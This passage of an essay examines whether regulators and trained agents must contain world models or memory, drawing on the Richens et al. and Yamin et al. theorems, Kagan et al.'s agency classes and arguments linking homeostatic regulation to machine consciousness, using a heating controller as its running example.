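The controller might also carry the information without using it, like Dretske's picture pasted over a hole. Researchers therefore alter the internal states too. If they copy the controller's memory from a cold day into it on a mild day, and it heats as it would in the cold, the memory controls its heating. Richens and colleagues warn that this reasoning can be circular, because an agent that responds sensibly to all such changes must already have a causal model. The warning is fair if researchers assume that the agent will respond sensibly, but less so if they test it by experiment.

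A third method is to change the environment, as in the insulation test. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that any agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Adapting to a single change is much weaker evidence of such a model, since even an ordinary thermostat still works with new insulation.

### What an agent with many goals must contain

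The 2025 theorem relies only on an agent's choices, so it applies even if nobody can look inside. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
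- The agent observes the whole state.
- The agent receives a goal as an input, and always does the same thing given the same goal and history.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The number n is the goal's depth.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

From the policy of any agent like this, an observer can calculate each P with an error of at most

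√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The observer offers the agent a series of either-or goals and sees which half it pursues. Suppose that, because of random draughts, turning the heater off for an hour has a 30% chance of letting the house fall below 19 °C. The agent has to repeat this 20 times, and it succeeds either if the house falls below 19 °C at most r times or if it does so more than r times. The observer raises r by one each time. If r is 5, "more than 5" is more likely, at about 58%. If r is 6, "at most 6" is more likely, at about 61%. A perfect agent therefore switches to "at most" when r reaches 6, and the observer can infer that the probability is between about 28% and 33%. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which widens the range.

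The table gives the largest possible error for several agents.

| Depth of goals (n) | Shortfall from the best possible success (δ) | True probability | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 30% | 33 |
| 50 | 5% | 30% | 9.5 |
| 500 | 50% | 30% | 4.1 |
| 50 | 5% | 1% | 2.1 |

Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate. The third agent may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent, but the probability can still be estimated more accurately from its policy than from the second agent's. The last row shows that the guarantee allows an event with a probability of 1%, such as a burst pipe, to be missing from the model altogether.

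With a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if all of an agent's goals concern the next state, even a perfect policy sets no bounds on the probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is more likely to work. For example, heating is a better way to warm the house than not heating, whether it works 99% of the time or 60%.

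They also tested a simplified version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem strictly guaranteed nothing about any of the agents, but the average error was still low. This suggests that the method can work even when agents fail at some goals, at least in a small environment that the agent can see completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that a narrower set of goals is enough.

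The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal one. If the assumptions of Richens and colleagues' theorem hold, an agent trained by a model-free method still learns a model, because the information ends up in its policy. This result is much stronger than the 1970 good regulator theorem, which a constant policy can satisfy. Still, Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet their conditions. Brooks could accept that an observer can calculate a model from such a table and still deny that the agent consults one.

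### What a controller with one goal must remember

The heating controller has only one goal and doesn't take goals as an input, so an observer can't offer it a choice between two. Turning its dial would change the target, but the theorem requires goals with several stages, such as cooling the house to 17 °C, then warming it to 21 °C, and repeating this a set number of times. A controller with a single goal may contain a world model, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it to.

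Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a result that can apply to a single goal. Their agent faces one of several environments without being told which. Suppose two of these environments bring it to the same observed state but require different actions there, and the wrong action substantially hurts performance. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must then have different memories in the two cases, at least on average. This is because an agent with the same goal and memory would act the same way in that state, and no single way of acting is right in both environments.

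The heated house is a good example because the controller decides only every ten minutes. Suppose the house is at 20.2 °C.

| Outdoor temperature | After ten minutes with the heater on | After ten minutes with it off | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 20.7 °C | 19.7 °C | Off |
| −5 °C | 20.4 °C | 19.4 °C | On |

A controller that measures only the present indoor temperature has to respond to the same reading in the same way on a mild day and a cold one, so it is wrong on one of them. A controller that also stores its last reading and last action can do better. If the house was at about 20 °C and the heater was off, a fall of 0.5 degrees indicates a mild day and a fall of 0.8 degrees a cold one.

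But the memory needs only one bit, to record whether to stop heating at 20 °C or slightly above. It doesn't need to store the outdoor temperature. If the controller could switch every few seconds, it could work without memory by heating whenever the room was below 20 °C on both days.

Yamin and colleagues tested their result in a simulated maze called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent's goal is to reach the end of either the upper or lower arm. In half the runs, the commands for up and down are reversed. (Ashby gave his homeostat the same kind of problem when he reversed a connection.) The agent can discover the reversal only by trying a command at the fork.

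| Network | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Last three observations, with actions | 88% |
| Learned memory of observations | 75% |
| Learned memory of observations and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told about the reversal | 100% |
| Learned memory, and told about the reversal | 78% |

The network without memory did worse than guessing at the fork, which would succeed half the time. Yamin and colleagues explain that contradictory training signals stopped it from settling on either arm. The theorem doesn't predict this effect of training. In the last row, a network with a learned memory did no better than 78% even when it was given the answer, so its failures probably came from the difficulty of training such networks.

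The probes gave clearer results. When the agents first reached the fork, a probe could not predict from their internal states whether the commands were reversed. On later visits, its predictions were right at least 97% of the time for the networks with memory, and no better than chance for the network without memory.

Yamin and colleagues prove that the effects of actions can be recovered from memory if the memory is also good enough to predict the results of a range of extra goals, each of which tests what happens in the next step. In ForkWorld, they trained a decoder to predict the agent's next position at the fork. With the learned memory of observations, the decoder was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position. With the last three observations, it was wrong 33% of the time, compared with 47%. The network with the last three observations was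 better at the task even though its memory was less decodable, so success at the task is a poor guide to how much of a model a memory contains.

### Is the trained controller an agent?

Some definitions of agency refer to what a system can do. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, note that definitions like these, such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi's, may count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent. They think most people would reject this. They also reject a proposal by Abel and colleagues that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, because agency would then no longer be an objective feature of a system. Their own test concerns how a system transforms its inputs:

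- A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory.
- A Class II system has internal states that carry traces of past inputs, but it follows a fixed rule.
- A Class III system changes its own rule as a result of what it has done.

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents. They don't claim that every Class III system is one.

Kagan and colleagues treat the thermostat as the clearest case of Class I, but they also list "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II, and a bang-bang controller is one that is either fully on or fully off. Their simulation doesn't settle which class thermostats belong to, because the simulated thermostat switches according to a clock, whatever its input. A household thermostat with a magnet belongs in Class II, because the position of its contacts depends on the past, which Kagan and colleagues treat as a sign of memory.

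The homeostat and the ultrastable thermostat belong in Class III because they change their own connections. The trained controller belongs there while it is learning. Once training stops, its weights stay fixed and it drops to Class I or II, although it heats the house just as before. Kagan and colleagues would apparently keep a controller with a learned memory in Class III, where they put recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back to themselves). But a recurrent network with fixed weights updates its memory by a fixed rule, which is how they define Class II.

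One can describe the same change as a change of state or a change of rule. The memory that records whether the day is cold also changes how the controller responds to 20.2 °C. The classes are useful for describing machines, but the line between the second and the third is less objective than Kagan and colleagues hoped.

### From regulation to machine consciousness

Some people have tried to get from good regulation to experience. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, describe the argument without naming anyone who makes it. In outline, it goes as follows:

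1. Every good regulator of a system contains a model of that system.
2. A sufficiently advanced machine regulates its environment well.
3. The machine therefore contains a model of its environment.
4. Containing such a model is enough for some form of cognition or experience.

Bishop and Nasuto accept the first step of the argument but reject the last. They say the 1970 theorem gives a condition that regulators must meet but doesn't establish what is sufficient for consciousness. They add that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the relevant sense, yet "no one concludes it is conscious".

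Bishop and Nasuto's main point is right, and would be even if the good regulator theorem proved more than it does. Their example is weaker, because Chalmers takes the conscious thermostat seriously and anyone who agrees with him won't see it as a counterexample. Bishop and Nasuto also concede too much by accepting the first step of the argument, which claims more than the 1970 theorem proves.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues could replace the first step for a machine with many goals and would provide a much richer model. The fourth step would still need a separate argument. Richens and colleagues mention that some theories of consciousness assume that conscious agents have world models. On those theories, having a world model removes one reason to deny that a machine is conscious, but it may not be enough to make the machine conscious.

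### An artificial agent with three needs

In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) start from feelings instead of models. They think the most basic form of consciousness is affect, such as hunger, pain or the alarm of suffocation, and that it evolved from homeostasis. Reflexes are enough as long as the surroundings are normal. In a burning building, an animal's usual breathing fails and it has to try new things. Solms and colleagues say it uses feeling to tell whether each one is making matters better or worse.

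The agent is a program that moves around a simple virtual world and has to meet three needs to "survive". Other programs simulate its body and surroundings. At each step they send it a limited set of observations, and it returns an action. These observations and actions form its Markov blanket. The agent has no direct access to the state of its body, so it has to infer its needs and can get them wrong. It selects the need that matters most, chooses the course of action with the lowest expected free energy, and reassesses how confident it should be as events unfold.

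The agent keeps its needs separate. If it added them up, it could make up for a lack of oxygen by cooling down, and an animal that did this would suffocate. Solms and colleagues suggest that feelings may differ in quality because needs differ in kind.

Solms and colleagues propose a test for feelings taken from animal research. Zebrafish will return to a place where they have received a drug such as cocaine, although the drug meets no bodily need. An obvious explanation is that they like how it feels. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness chose this as the most convincing single test for consciousness in non-humans. For the artificial agent, the equivalent of the drug is a signal that used to accompany something it needed but no longer does. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent will keep returning to the signal until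 the unmet need becomes too strong to ignore.

This is only a prediction. The paper gives no measurements of how often the agent returned or for how long, and its interpretation of the test refers to "putative results". Solms and colleagues also concede that passing would show nothing concrete about experience, because a system without feelings could pass if it had a faulty sensor. They argue instead from the mechanism, in which the agent has its own limited point of view, its states are good or bad for it, and it is uncertain about them. They think such an agent "may plausibly be said to feel something", even if someone merely nudges it away from its preferred state and it has to work out how it is doing.

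A sceptic can accept this description of the mechanism and reject the conclusion. The agent's estimates are "subjective" in that they belong to it and may differ from the facts, but it doesn't follow that there is something it is like to have them. A thermostat's strip can also differ in temperature from the room, as when a lamp warms it, and the thermostat has no other access to the room.

Solms and colleagues try to close this gap with a thought experiment. They say a "zombie" with no felt uncertainty would notice that the drug contained no nutrition and stop going back. But the zombie would notice because it had accurate information about its body. An agent without feelings would be fooled too if it had the same poor information and did the same calculations as an agent with feelings. The comparison shows that uncertainty affects behaviour, but doesn't show whether anyone feels it.

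One could also give the heating controller three needs like the agent's, say warmth, dry air and a charged battery, and a program that infers each from unreliable sensors. It would then have much of the structure that Solms and colleagues describe, which many people would take as a reason to doubt that the structure is enough. Solms and colleagues could answer that the house's warmth matters only to its owner, whereas their agent's needs are its own. But the agent's body is a set of variables in another program, and if the agent "dies", someone can restart it. Solms and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Anil Seth's concession that robots with physical bodies could have real needs for energy and repair, but this doesn't obviously extend to a simulated body.

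Bishop and Nasuto would object on similar grounds. They think consciousness depends on a system that produces and repairs its own parts, as a cell does. They say a network based on active inference can anticipate events without being alive, because people build and maintain its predictive model. Solms and colleagues reply to a related objection, that someone programmed the agent's preferences in advance, by pointing out that evolution did the same for people. This answers the objection about programming, since having preferences set in advance doesn't rule out having feelings, but it doesn't show that an agent can be conscious without a body that maintains itself. Bishop and Nasuto still have to explain why self-maintenance should produce experience when regulation and inference do not.
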